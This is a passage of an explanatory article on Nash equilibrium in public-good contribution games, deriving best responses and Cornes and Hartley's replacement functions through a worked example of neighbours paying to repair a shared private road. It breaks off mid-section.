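# Nash equilibrium in contribution games: finding best responses and the equilibrium total when others' contributions are unseen

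## What is a contribution game, and what does a participant not know?

In a contribution game, several people each decide how much to put into a common pool, and everyone's payoff depends on the pool's total. The money pays for a public good, which benefits everyone in the group, whoever paid for it. Economists usually treat charitable giving this way. Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund explain in *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory* that a gift that helps a charity's recipients also benefits everyone else who cares about them. Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, applies the same reasoning to village infrastructure in Kenya, campaign funds for political parties and national defence within alliances. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, add open-source software and global environmental problems. The model behind most of this work comes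 from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*.

A private road shared by several households is a small, everyday example of a contribution game. In Britain, the residents of an "unadopted" road have to maintain it themselves, and *Up for adoption*, an online article about such roads, mentions streets where the neighbours might all chip in to have the potholes filled. Suppose each household puts money in a sealed envelope, and a contractor does as much work as the total buys. Each household would like a smoother road but would also like to keep its money, and it benefits from any repairs its neighbours pay for. It must decide how much to put in without knowing what is in the other envelopes.

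The New Hampshire General Court's *Repair of Roads Not Maintained by a Municipality* requires residential owners who share a private road and have no agreement about its upkeep to each contribute "equitably", and lets them go to court to enforce this. A contribution game describes the case where no contract, statute or court compels anyone to contribute.

### The model

Number the participants from 1 to $n$. Participant $i$ starts with an income $w_i$ and gives an amount $g_i$, which can be anything from nothing to the whole income. What $i$ keeps is $i$'s private consumption, $x_i$. The total, $G$, is the sum of all contributions, and the others' total, $G_{-i}$, is the sum of all contributions except $i$'s own. So

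$$x_i = w_i - g_i, \qquad G = g_i + G_{-i},$$

and participant $i$ ends up with a payoff $u_i(x_i, G)$. One unit of money buys one unit of the public good, so $G$ is both the money in the pool and the amount of the good.

Cornes and Hartley (2003) state the assumptions behind these symbols in *Aggregative Public Good Games*. Payoffs rise with private consumption and with the total. Everyone faces the same cost for a unit of the public good. Both goods are normal, so a richer person wants more of each. Contributions cannot be negative, so a participant cannot take out what the neighbours have paid in and spend it on private consumption.

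Bergstrom and colleagues also assume that only the sum of contributions matters. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* separates such cases from "weakest link" cases, where the outcome depends on the smallest effort. If neighbours pool their money and hire one contractor to maintain a road, the sum counts. On some unadopted roads, though, each household maintains only the stretch outside its own door, and the worst stretch may decide whether a car gets through. The model of Bergstrom and colleagues doesn't cover those roads.

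A participant's payoff depends on the others' contributions only through their sum, $G_{-i}$. A household with nineteen neighbours therefore has to guess one total rather than nineteen separate contributions.

### Three people with incomes 10, 8 and 3

Let three people have incomes 10, 8 and 3, and let each person's payoff be private consumption times the total:

$$u_i = x_i \times G.$$

Call them participants 1, 2 and 3, in that order. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, point out that a payoff of this form also turns up in a rather different setting. Suppose people pledge money towards a project whose cost nobody knows yet, and get their pledges back if the sum falls short. Each person's payoff is then what the project is worth to them minus their pledge, multiplied by the probability that the pledges suffice. (Some economists call that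 refundable version a subscription game and keep the name "contribution game" for the version without refunds, which is the one meant here.)

If nobody gives, the total is zero and so are all three payoffs. If each gives 1, the total is 3, and the payoffs are 9 × 3 = 27, 7 × 3 = 21 and 2 × 3 = 6. If participant 1 then gives 2 instead of 1, participant 1's payoff rises to 8 × 4 = 32. Participant 2's payoff also rises to 28, and participant 3's to 8, although neither of them has given more. Participant 1 has no reason to count those gains, because participant 1's payoff does not include them.

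The marginal rate of substitution is the amount of private consumption a participant would give up for one more unit of the public good. For the payoff $x_i \times G$ and small changes, it equals $x_i / G$, so it is higher when the participant has kept more and the total is smaller. Someone who has kept 8 when the total is 4 would give up private consumption at a rate of 2 units per unit of the public good. The rate falls to half a unit for someone who has kept 4 when the total is 8.

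### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A participant's best response is the contribution that gives them the highest payoff, given the others' total. In symbols, it is the $g_i$ between 0 and $w_i$ that makes $u_i(w_i - g_i,\; g_i + G_{-i})$ as large as possible. For participant 1, with an income of 10, a few trial values show how it works:

| Participant 1 gives | Payoff if the others' total is 4 | Payoff if the others' total is 8 |
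|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 10 × 8 = 80 |
| 1 | 9 × 5 = 45 | 9 × 9 = 81 |
| 2 | 8 × 6 = 48 | 8 × 10 = 80 |
| 3 | 7 × 7 = 49 | 7 × 11 = 77 |
| 4 | 6 × 8 = 48 | 6 × 12 = 72 |
| 5 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 5 × 13 = 65 |

Participant 1 does best by giving 3 if the others give 4 between them, and by giving 1 if they give 8. So participant 1 needs some idea of the others' total before choosing, but the sealed envelopes hide it.

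Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, introduced the concept economists use to deal with this difficulty. A Nash equilibrium of a contribution game is a set of contributions $(g_1^*, \dots, g_n^*)$ in which each one is a best response to the rest. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, give the same definition for games in general, with strategies in place of contributions. In an equilibrium on the shared road, when the neighbours open the envelopes, no household wishes it had put in a different amount, given what the others put in.

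Equilibrium doesn't require everyone to give. With two people, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* lists equilibria in which both contribute, only one does, or neither does. The group may also do poorly in equilibrium, because everybody ignores what a larger gift of their own would bring to the others, as participant 1 did in the numbers above.

The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* separates the definition of Nash equilibrium into two parts. Each player's action is the best one given that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. A participant can choose the best action for their beliefs without help, but getting those beliefs right is much harder when they can't see the others' contributions.

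### The linear game, and why curvature matters

Many laboratory experiments use a simpler game in which the difficulty doesn't arise. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, describes a typical design. Four students sit at a table with five dollars each. Without talking, each puts some, all or none of the money in an envelope. The experimenter adds up the contributions, doubles the sum and divides it equally among the four. If everyone gives everything, each student goes home with ten dollars. But each dollar a student contributes returns only fifty cents to that student, whatever the other three do.

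In general the linear payoff is

$$u_i = w_i - g_i + aG,$$

where $a$, the marginal per capita return, is what each member of the group gets from one unit in the pool. In Ledyard's design it is one half. Menietti and colleagues give the condition that creates the conflict, $1/n < a < 1$. Because $a$ is below 1, the giver loses $1 - a$ on every unit. Because $na$ is above 1, the group as a whole gains. Giving nothing is then a dominant strategy, that is, a choice that is best whatever the others do.

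Take participant 1 again, with an income of 10, and put $a$ at one half. If the others' total is 4, giving nothing brings 12, giving 1 brings 11.5, giving 2 brings 11, and so on down. If the others' total is 8, all these payoffs are 2 higher and their order is unchanged. Participant 1 could open every envelope on the table and still have no reason to change the choice. In the linear game, then, not seeing the others' contributions costs a self-interested participant nothing. (Plenty of people in laboratories do give something, but that is a separate matter.)

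The payoff $x \times G$ behaves differently because it is concave in the participant's own contribution, so each further unit adds less than the one before, and eventually further units lower the payoff. In the table's middle column the steps are +5, +3, +1, −1, −3. Since the first units raise the payoff and the later ones lower it, the best choice is to give some but not all.

It also matters where the curvature sits. Menietti and colleagues write the payoff as a sum, $u(x_i) + v(G)$, and consider bending one part at a time. If only the private part is concave, one more unit of public good is worth the same however large the pool already is. The participant again has a dominant strategy, though now it can be a positive amount. If instead the public part is concave, another unit is worth less when the neighbours have already given a lot, and the best contribution depends on theirs. That second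 case is the one that makes unseen contributions a real problem. The product $x \times G$ belongs with it, since its logarithm is $\ln x + \ln G$, a sum of two concave functions, and taking logarithms does not change which of two certain outcomes a person prefers. (With uncertain outcomes it can.)

Concave payoffs also have a practical advantage for experimenters. In the linear game the self-interested choice is to contribute zero, so any other choice benefits the group. Menietti and colleagues object that an experimenter therefore cannot tell a generous participant from a confused one by looking at the contributions. When the equilibrium lies inside the range of possible contributions, a participant can also give less than the equilibrium amount, or more than would be good even for the group, and those choices look like mistakes.

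### What the participant does not know

In each of these games, participants choose their contributions without seeing the others'. How much this matters depends on what else a participant knows, and three situations need different treatment.

The neighbours know each other's incomes and how much each cares about the road, and the only thing they don't know is what the others put in their envelopes. Game theorists call this complete information. Participant 1 knows that the other two have incomes of 8 and 3 and the payoff $x \times G$, and can therefore work out what each of them would give in reply to any total. They can do the same for participant 1. In the 1994 seminar on Nash's work, the economist Jörgen Weibull described the standard reading of equilibrium as one in which rational players who know the whole game play it once. In his doctoral thesis, Nash called this reading "quite strongly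 a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". It requires each neighbour to do the calculation and trust the others to do it too.

**Private incomes or tastes.** Here participant 1 knows their own income is 10 but not whether the next household has 8 or 3. Barbieri and Malueg model this by drawing each person's income at random from a probability distribution. Everybody knows the distributions, but each person sees only their own income. Participant 1 cannot work out $G_{-i}$, because it depends on the others' incomes. Instead, participant 1 has to weigh its possible values by their probabilities. The neighbours face the same uncertainty about participant 1, so their contributions depend on what someone in participant 1's place would give at each possible income. The solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each participant knows only their own type (here, their income) and best-responds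 to the expected behaviour of the others. It gives each participant a rule that sets a contribution for every possible income, instead of a single amount.

A participant may see only their own contributions and payoffs. *Directional learning and the provisioning of public goods* (Nax and Perc, 2015) studies players who do not know the rate of return, who the other players are, how many there are, what they do or what they earn. These players cannot calculate a best response because they do not know the payoff formula. They can only play repeatedly and watch their own payoffs. If giving more came with a higher payoff last time, a player becomes more inclined to give, and if it came with a lower one, less inclined.

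Nash considered players roughly like these. Weibull quotes a passage of Nash's thesis in which the participants need not understand the game or reason in any complicated way. They only gather experience of each option's payoffs, and Nash argued that if their behaviour settles into stable frequencies, those frequencies form an equilibrium. But Nash's players meet opponents drawn at random from large populations, and each learns the average payoff of every option. Learning is harder in a small group with the same few neighbours year after year. A household that gives more one year and finds the road better the next cannot tell whether its own money made the difference, because the neighbours may have changed their contributions too.

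## How does a participant choose if the others' total is known?

Suppose one household on the road is the last to contribute, and its neighbours have already added up what they put in. The last household knows this total and cannot change it, so it only has to choose its own contribution. Trying whole numbers in the earlier table gave participant 1's best response, but a little calculus gives it for any income and any total from the others.

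### The first-order condition

The best response makes $u_i(w_i - g_i,\; G_{-i} + g_i)$ as large as possible. A slightly larger contribution affects this payoff in two ways. It reduces private consumption, which lowers the payoff, and it adds to the total, which raises it. The net effect is

$$\frac{du_i}{dg_i} = -\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial G}.$$

If the best choice is to give something but not everything, this expression has to be zero there. If it were positive, giving a little more would help, and if it were negative, giving a little less would. Setting it to zero and dividing by $\partial u_i / \partial x_i$ gives the first-order condition:

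$$\frac{\partial u_i / \partial G}{\partial u_i / \partial x_i} = 1.$$

The left side is the marginal rate of substitution. The right side is the cost of one more unit of the public good, which is one unit of private consumption. A participant willing to give up 2 units of private consumption for one more unit of the public good should contribute more.

A participant who gives nothing can't give less, so only a gain from giving more would upset that choice. The condition becomes an inequality: giving nothing is best if the marginal rate of substitution is at most 1 when the participant keeps the whole income and the total is $G_{-i}$. (At the other end, giving everything requires a rate of at least 1. That never happens with the payoff $x \times G$, because anyone who keeps nothing gets a payoff of zero.)

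With the payoff $x \times G$ the marginal rate of substitution is $x_i / G$, so a contributor gives until private consumption equals the total. That means $w_i - g_i = G_{-i} + g_i$, or $g_i = (w_i - G_{-i})/2$. The formula turns negative once the others' total exceeds the participant's income, and there the inequality takes over. The full best response is

$$g_i = \max\left\{\frac{w_i - G_{-i}}{2},\; 0\right\}.$$

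For participant 1, with an income of 10, it gives these answers:

| Others' total | Participant 1 gives | Participant 1 keeps | Total | Marginal rate of substitution | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 36 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 64 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0.83 | 120 |

In the last row, participant 1 would pay only 0.83 for another unit of the public good, which costs 1. Participant 2, with an income of 8, stops giving when the others' total reaches 8, and participant 3 stops when it reaches 3.

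### Why concavity matters

The first-order condition is necessary for an interior best choice, but it isn't always sufficient, because a payoff also has zero slope at a minimum. Suppose a road repair does little good until the neighbours have paid for a lot of it, and participant 1's payoff is $x + G^2/12$. If the others' total is 4, the slope is zero when participant 1 gives 2, but this is the worst contribution available. It yields a payoff of 11, while giving nothing yields about 11.3 and giving all 10 yields about 16.3.

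Concavity rules this out, because the slope of a concave payoff only falls as the contribution grows. Once it reaches zero it can't become positive again, so the point where it reaches zero is the top. In the running example, when the others' total is 4, participant 1's payoff is

$$(10 - g)(4 + g) = 49 - (g - 3)^2,$$

which is highest at $g = 3$ and falls away on both sides.

Cornes and Hartley show that a participant has a single best response under a weaker assumption, strict quasiconcavity. Under this assumption, if a participant is indifferent between two combinations of private consumption and public good, a mixture of the two is better than either. They also note that the payoff need not be smooth.

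### Acting as if the others' gifts were income

There is another way to reach the same answer, and it makes the effect of the others' total easier to see. Add $G_{-i}$ to both sides of the budget $x_i + g_i = w_i$:

$$x_i + G = w_i + G_{-i}.$$

Cornes and Hartley call $w_i + G_{-i}$ the participant's "full income". The participant chooses as if spending it on two goods, private consumption and the public good, each at a price of 1. Let $f_i$ be the amount of the public good the participant would buy at each full income. The participant then contributes whatever part of that amount the others haven't already covered.

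With the payoff $x \times G$, a participant splits full income (their own income plus the others' total) equally between private consumption $x$ and the total $G$. If participant 1 has an income of 10 and the others' total is 2, full income is 12 and participant 1 wants a total of 6. The others contribute 2 of that, so participant 1 gives 4. Participant 1 would end up with the same private consumption and the same total if the others gave nothing and participant 1's own income were 12.

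The comparison with a shopper breaks down when the neighbours have given a great deal. If the others' total is 12, full income is 22, and a shopper would choose 11 of each good. Participant 1 would like to take 1 unit out of the pool and spend it privately, which would raise the payoff from 120 to 121. The rules don't allow it, so participant 1 keeps 10 and gives nothing. In general, then,

$$g_i = \max\{f_i(w_i + G_{-i}) - G_{-i},\; 0\}.$$

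Menietti and colleagues and Faias and colleagues both write the choice in this form. One consequence is that in any equilibrium

$$G \ge f_i(w_i + G_{-i})$$

for every participant. The two sides are equal for anyone who contributes, and for anyone else the total is already at least as large as they would have bought. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1992), in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods*, start their proof from this inequality, because it holds for everyone and they don't need to know in advance who gives.

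### How much less to give when others give more

Suppose the neighbours put in one more unit. Full income rises by one unit, and the total that participant $i$ wants rises by $f_i'$, the share of an extra unit of income that $i$ would spend on the public good. Cornes and Hartley call this share the marginal propensity to contribute. The pool has already grown by a whole unit, so a contributor changes the gift by

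$$\frac{dg_i}{dG_{-i}} = f_i' - 1.$$

Both goods are normal by assumption. Since the public good is normal, a richer person wants more of it, so $f_i'$ is above 0 and the slope is above −1. Since private consumption is also normal, some of the extra income goes there, so $f_i'$ is below 1 and the slope is below 0. When the neighbours give more, a contributor therefore gives less, but cuts back by less than they added, so the total rises.

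The slope depends on tastes. In the running example it is −1/2, because a participant spends half of any extra income on each good. Someone whose payoff is $x^2 \times G$ spends only a third of full income on the public good, so the slope is −2/3. With an income of 10 and an others' total of 2, this person gives 2, while participant 1 gives 4. Someone whose payoff is $x \times G^2$ spends two thirds of full income on the public good, so the slope is −1/3. With the same income and others' total, this person gives 6.

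When the slope is exactly −1, the participant tops up the others' contributions to a fixed total. With the payoff $x + 6 \ln G$, for example, the first-order condition is $6/G = 1$, so the participant wants a total of 6 whatever their income, provided they can afford it. They give 4 if the others give 2, and 1 if the others give 5. Until the others' contributions reach 6, each extra unit they give reduces the participant's contribution by one, so the total doesn't change.

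Ley also concludes from normality that once a participant has stopped giving, larger gifts from the others never make them start again, because each extra unit the others give raises the total the participant wants by less than one unit. Some participants never stop, however much the others give. Cornes and Hartley give the example of a person whose desired private consumption levels off below their income as the total grows. Someone with an income of 10 who never wants to keep more than 7 will always give at least 3.

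The slope also determines how much participant 1 loses by guessing wrong. Suppose participant 1 expects the others to give 4 and therefore gives 3, but they actually give 8. Participant 1 gets a payoff of 77, whereas the best response, giving 1, would have yielded 81. The guess was off by 4, so the contribution was off by 2, and the loss is 2 squared. As long as both the guess and the true figure are low enough for participant 1 to want to contribute, the loss is a quarter of the squared error in the guess. An error of 1 therefore reduces the payoff by only a quarter of a unit. An error of 10 can reduce it from 25 to 0, which happens if participant 1 gives nothing because they expect 10 from the others, and the others also give nothing.

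Small deviations from the best response therefore reduce the payoff very little. This helps a participant who has to guess, but Menietti and colleagues consider it a drawback in laboratory experiments, because players have less incentive to find the exact answer as they get closer to it.

### When the others' total doesn't matter

When the slope is 0, the participant gives the same amount whatever the others give, so they don't need to know the others' total. The linear game is the simplest case. Its marginal rate of substitution is a constant, $a$, that is below 1, so the inequality for giving nothing always holds.

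A positive contribution can be dominant too, if only the private part of the payoff is concave. Suppose the neighbours contribute hours of work instead of money. The first hour with a shovel costs little, and the tenth is exhausting. If $c(g_i)$ is the cost of $g_i$ hours and each hour of anyone's work is worth $a$ to every household, the payoff is

$$u_i = w_i - c(g_i) + a(G_{-i} + g_i),$$

and the first-order condition is $c'(g_i) = a$. The others' total has dropped out.

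Suppose the cost is $g^2/8$ and $a$ is one half. The marginal cost is $g/4$, and setting it equal to $1/2$ gives a best contribution of 2 hours. If income is 10 and the others contribute 4 hours in total, contributing 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 hours gives a payoff of 12, 12.375, 12.5, 12.375 or 12, respectively. If the others contribute 8 hours, each payoff is 2 higher, so 2 hours is still best.

Keser (1995), in *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, ran a laboratory experiment on a game of this type. According to Menietti and colleagues, players received a linear return from the pool and a quadratic payoff from the money they kept, and the dominant strategy was to contribute 35 percent of their starting money. Menietti and colleagues prefer a cost that rises in steps. Suppose a unit in the pool is worth 0.5 to the giver, the first 2 units cost 0.3 each, and every later unit costs 0.7. Each of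 the first 2 units gains the giver 0.2 and each later unit loses 0.2, so the best contribution is exactly 2. The slope of the payoff jumps from positive to negative at the best choice and is never zero, and a player who misses by one unit loses 0.2.

With a concave benefit, the best contribution depends on the others' again. Keep the cost at $g^2/8$, but let the benefit from the road be $2 \ln G$, so that each further hour of work improves it less. The first-order condition becomes

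$$\frac{g_i}{4} = \frac{2}{G_{-i} + g_i}.$$

A household does 2 hours if the others do 2, and 1 hour if the others do 7.

### Each choice depends on the others

The last household to pay in can simply apply its best response, but nobody is last when all the envelopes are sealed. In the running example the three best responses are

$$g_1 = \max\left\{\frac{10 - g_2 - g_3}{2}, 0\right\}, \quad g_2 = \max\left\{\frac{8 - g_1 - g_3}{2}, 0\right\}, \quad g_3 = \max\left\{\frac{3 - g_1 - g_2}{2}, 0\right\}.$$

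Participant 1 needs $g_2$ and $g_3$ to work out $g_1$, but participants 2 and 3 need $g_1$ to work out theirs.

If each of the three participants assumes that the other two give nothing, they give 5, 4 and 1.5. The others' totals are then 5.5, 6.5 and 9, and the best responses to those are 2.25, 0.75 and 0, so all three have given too much. Repeatedly revising the contributions in this way is one method of looking for an equilibrium, but it doesn't converge in every group.

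Ley states the same problem for two people. If $(g_1^*, g_2^*)$ is an equilibrium, then $g_1^* = g_1(g_2^*)$ and $g_2^* = g_2(g_1^*)$, where $g_1(\cdot)$ and $g_2(\cdot)$ are the two best responses. Neither participant can work out what to give without knowing what the other gives, so the equations have to be solved together, which one can do by graphing both best responses and finding where they cross. Each further participant adds another equation and another unknown, which is why Cornes and Hartley replace the best response with a function of the total alone.

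## How can the others' choices be removed from the problem?

Each of the three best responses in the running example depends on the other two. Cornes and Hartley avoid this circularity by asking how much participant $i$ must be giving if $i$ has chosen well and the total, including $i$'s own contribution, is $G$, rather than what $i$ should give when the others give $G_{-i}$.

### The replacement function

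By the first-order condition, a contributor's marginal rate of substitution equals 1 at $x_i = w_i - g_i$ and $G = G_{-i} + g_i$. The others' total enters only through the sum $G_{-i} + g_i$, so replacing that sum with $G$ leaves a condition on just $x_i$ and $G$. Solving it for $x_i$ with $G$ held fixed gives the private consumption at which participant $i$ would give up exactly one unit of it for one more unit of the public good. Cornes and Hartley write this solution as $\psi_i(G)$. For a given $G$, it depends on $i$'s tastes but not on $i$'s income.

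A contributor keeps $\psi_i(G)$ and gives the rest of their income. If $\psi_i(G)$ is larger than the income, the participant would like to keep more money than they have. Their marginal rate of substitution is then below 1 even when they keep everything, so they give nothing. One formula covers both cases:

$$r_i(G) = \max\{w_i - \psi_i(G),\; 0\}.$$

Cornes and Hartley call $r_i$ the replacement function. Because both goods are normal, $\psi_i$ rises with $G$, so $r_i$ falls as the total grows. It usually reaches zero at some total, the participant's dropout value, and remains zero for all larger totals.

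In the running example a contributor keeps exactly as much as the total, so $\psi_i(G) = G$ for all three people, and

$$r_i(G) = \max\{w_i - G,\; 0\}.$$

Their dropout values are their incomes, 10, 8 and 3. For other payoff functions, only $\psi_i$ changes. A participant whose payoff is $x^2 \times G$ keeps $2G$ and gives $w_i - 2G$, and one whose payoff is $x \times G^2$ keeps $G/2$ and gives $w_i - G/2$. Each participant gives nothing once their formula reaches zero.

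Anyone who already has the best response can skip the first-order condition. *Multiple-aggregate games* (Dickson, 2017) describes replacing $G_{-i}$ in the best response with $G - g_i$, then solving for $g_i$. In the running example, $g_i = (w_i - G_{-i})/2$ becomes $g_i = (w_i - G + g_i)/2$, which again gives $g_i = w_i - G$.

The name comes from a thought experiment. Suppose the pool holds 6, we take some money out, and participant 1 makes a best response to what is left.

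| Taken out of the 6 | Left in the pool | Participant 1 puts in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.5 |

Only when 4 comes out does participant 1 replace exactly what is missing, and $r_1(6) = 10 - 6 = 4$.

The argument of the replacement function always includes the participant's own contribution, so the 6 in $r_1(6) = 4$ includes participant 1's 4. If the neighbours' envelopes hold 6, participant 1's best response is 2, not 4. This makes the total 8, and $r_1(8) = 2$.

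For the same reason, the function has a lower limit. On their own, participants 1, 2 and 3 would give 5, 4 and 1.5, which Cornes and Hartley call their standalone values. Participant 1 would never leave the total below 5. Putting $G = 3$ into the formula gives a contribution of 7, which would require the others' contributions to sum to −4.

The replacement function is also steeper than the best response. An extra unit from the others changes a contributor's gift by $f_i' - 1$ and raises the total by $f_i'$, the marginal propensity to contribute. Per unit of the *total*, the gift therefore changes by

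$$r_i'(G) = \frac{f_i' - 1}{f_i'}.$$

With the payoff $x \times G$, the replacement function has a slope of −1, while the best response has a slope of −1/2. As $f_i'$ approaches zero, the replacement function gets steeper without limit. When $f_i'$ equals zero, a case covered below, it is no longer a function.

### One equation for the total

In a Nash equilibrium with total $G^*$, every contribution is a best response, so each participant gives $r_i(G^*)$. Since the contributions add up to the total,

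$$r_1(G^*) + r_2(G^*) + \dots + r_n(G^*) = G^*.$$

Conversely, if $G^*$ solves this equation and each participant $i$ gives $r_i(G^*)$, the others' total for participant $i$ is $G^* - r_i(G^*)$. By the definition of the replacement function, $r_i(G^*)$ is a best response to that total. The equilibrium totals are therefore exactly the solutions of this one equation in one unknown, even with twenty households on the road.

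For the three people with incomes 10, 8 and 3, suppose first that all of them give something. Then

$$(10 - G) + (8 - G) + (3 - G) = G,$$

which yields $4G = 21$ and $G = 5.25$. But at that total participant 3 would be giving $3 - 5.25 = -2.25$, in other words taking 2.25 out of the pool. The assumption that all three give contradicts itself.

Suppose next that only participants 1 and 2 give. Then

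$$(10 - G) + (8 - G) = G,$$

so $3G = 18$ and $G = 6$. Participant 1 gives 4 and participant 2 gives 2. Participant 3's income is below 6, so participant 3 gives nothing, as assumed.

If participant 1 is the only giver, then $10 - G = G$ and the total is 5. This is below participant 2's dropout value of 8, so participant 2 would want to contribute.

Each contribution passes the test of the ordinary best response:

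| Participant | Income | Others' total | Best response | Payoff | Payoff after giving 1 more | Payoff after giving 1 less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | (10 − 2)/2 = 4 | 6 × 6 = 36 | 5 × 7 = 35 | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | (8 − 4)/2 = 2 | 6 × 6 = 36 | 5 × 7 = 35 | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | (3 − 6)/2 is negative, so 0 | 3 × 6 = 18 | 2 × 7 = 14 | not possible |

Participants 1 and 2 finish with the same payoff, although participant 1 started with 2 more. Cornes and Hartley prove that this happens whenever two contributors have the same tastes, since each keeps $\psi(G)$, which does not depend on income.

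Guessing who gives is convenient with three people, but the equation doesn't require it, because the maximum in each $r_i$ already deals with the people who drop out. One can try totals until the two sides agree:

| Total $G$ | $r_1(G)$ | $r_2(G)$ | $r_3(G)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The sum falls as $G$ rises, so the two can be equal at only one value of $G$, which is the core of the proof that the equilibrium is unique. A larger group only makes the sum longer, and there are quicker ways to find the contributors than trial and error. If seventeen more households with an income of 3 move into the road, each row of the table gains seventeen zeros and the total is still 6.

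### People with different tastes and costs

Nothing in the derivation requires the participants to be alike. Suppose participant 2 cares more about the road and has the payoff $x \times G^2$, while the other two keep $x \times G$. Participant 2's replacement function becomes $\max\{8 - G/2,\; 0\}$, and the equation with two givers is

$$(10 - G) + \left(8 - \frac{G}{2}\right) = G.$$

The total is 7.2. Participant 1 gives 2.8, participant 2 gives 4.4, and participant 3 still gives nothing. The first two contributions are best responses to each other. When participant 2 gives 4.4, participant 1 wants to give $(10 - 4.4)/2 = 2.8$. Participant 2 then has a full income of $8 + 2.8 = 10.8$ and wants two thirds of it, 7.2, spent on the public good. Participant 1 already gives 2.8 of that, so participant 2 gives the remaining 4.4.

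Cornes and Hartley also let the cost of contributing vary from person to person. One household may own a digger, say, and be able to do a unit's worth of repairs for less than a unit of money. If participant $i$ pays $p_i$ for each unit, the marginal rate of substitution has to equal $p_i$ instead of 1. With the payoff $x \times G$, the participant then keeps $p_i G$, and

$$r_i(G) = \max\left\{\frac{w_i}{p_i} - G,\; 0\right\}.$$

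If participant 2's cost falls from 1 to 0.8, the equation becomes $(10 - G) + (10 - G) = G$, because 8/0.8 is 10. The total rises from 6 to 6.67, and each participant now gives 3.33 units. Participant 1 gave 4 before, and their payoff rises from 36 to 44.4. Participant 2 spends 2.67, keeps 5.33, and has a payoff of 35.6, slightly less than before the cost fell.

The digger hurts its owner because the neighbour relies on it and contributes less. Cornes and Hartley show that a fall in one contributor's cost always benefits everybody else, but the contributor may gain or lose. If participant 2's cost drops to 0.5, the total is 8.67 and participant 2's payoff is 37.6, so a big enough fall does raise the contributor's own payoff.

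A replacement function exists only for some ways of combining contributions. *Disguised Aggregative Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) shows that, under mild smoothness conditions, the amount of the public good must be a sum in which each term depends on one person's contribution, or an increasing function of such a sum. Plain addition is the simplest case. If the amount were $g_1^2 + g_2^3 + g_3^4$, an extra unit from participant 1 would add $2g_1$, which participant 1 can work out without knowing the others' contributions. If the amount were $g_1 g_2 + g_3^2$, as when one household brings stone, another brings labour, and neither is any use without the other, an extra unit from participant 1 would add $g_2$. Participant 1 would then have to know $g_2$ as well as the overall amount.

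### Separable payoffs

When people contribute hours instead of money, it is often natural to write the payoff as a benefit minus a cost,

$$u_i = v_i(G) - c_i(g_i),$$

where $v_i$ is what the total is worth to participant $i$ and $c_i$ is the cost of $i$'s own effort. (Income is a constant here and drops out.) Economists call such a payoff separable, because the total and the participant's own contribution enter through separate terms. The first-order condition is

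$$v_i'(G) = c_i'(g_i).$$

For a given $G$ the left side is just a number. If each further hour costs more than the last, only one value of $g_i$ has that marginal cost, and finding it means inverting $c_i'$:

$$r_i(G) = (c_i')^{-1}\big(v_i'(G)\big).$$

If participant $i$'s marginal cost at zero work exceeds $v_i'(G)$, the participant does nothing. Setting the sum of the $r_i$ equal to $G$ gives the equilibrium, as before.

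Let three neighbours have the cost $g^2/8$ and the benefit $b_i \ln G$, with $b_i$ equal to 7, 6 and 3. The first-order condition is $b_i/G = g_i/4$, so $r_i(G) = 4b_i/G$. Adding up gives

$$\frac{4(7 + 6 + 3)}{G} = G,$$

so $G^2 = 64$ and the total is 8 hours. The neighbours work 3.5, 3 and 1.5 hours. For the first of them the marginal benefit is 7/8 and the marginal cost is 3.5/4, which is the same number.

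In this example everyone contributes something, however large the total, because the first few minutes of work are almost no burden and a longer-lasting road surface is always worth something. In the running example, by contrast, contributing the first unit means giving up a whole unit of private consumption, so participant 3 contributes nothing.

### When each unit costs the same

The inversion fails if the marginal cost never changes. Suppose every unit costs exactly 1, and the payoff is

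$$u_i = 2\theta_i \sqrt{G} - g_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how much participant $i$ values the public good. Payoffs of this general kind are common. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026), for instance, uses a model in which the benefit depends on the total and each contributor pays one for one. Let participants 1, 2 and 3 have $\theta = 3$, 2 and 1, and keep their incomes at 10, 8 and 3, so that each can afford the amounts below.

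The first-order condition is $\theta_i/\sqrt{G} = 1$, or

$$G = \theta_i^2.$$

The participant's own contribution no longer appears in it. As with the payoff $x + 6 \ln G$ earlier, each participant tops up the pool to a fixed total, which is 9 for participant 1, 4 for participant 2 and 1 for participant 3.

We can now apply the replacement question to participant 1. At a total above 9, participant 1 must be giving nothing. A total below 9 can't occur if participant 1 is choosing a best response, because participant 1 would top it up to 9. At a total of exactly 9, participant 1's best response can be any contribution from 0 to 9, depending on how much the others have put in.

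Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Joint Production Games and Share Functions*, explain the problem geometrically. On a graph of the best response against the others' total, two points on the same line of slope −1 have the same overall total but different contributions. Here a whole stretch of the graph has slope −1, so one overall total corresponds to many contributions. Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2019), in *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory*, avoid the problem by assuming that the best response always has a slope above −1. The overall total then always rises with the others' total, so one can work out the others' total from it.

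Without that assumption, the function has to be replaced with a correspondence, which assigns each total a set of contributions instead of a single one. *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (2024) defines the replacement correspondence as all the actions a player could have taken that are consistent with a given aggregate. A total is an equilibrium total if we can pick one contribution from each person's set so that they add up to it.

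That still settles the example:

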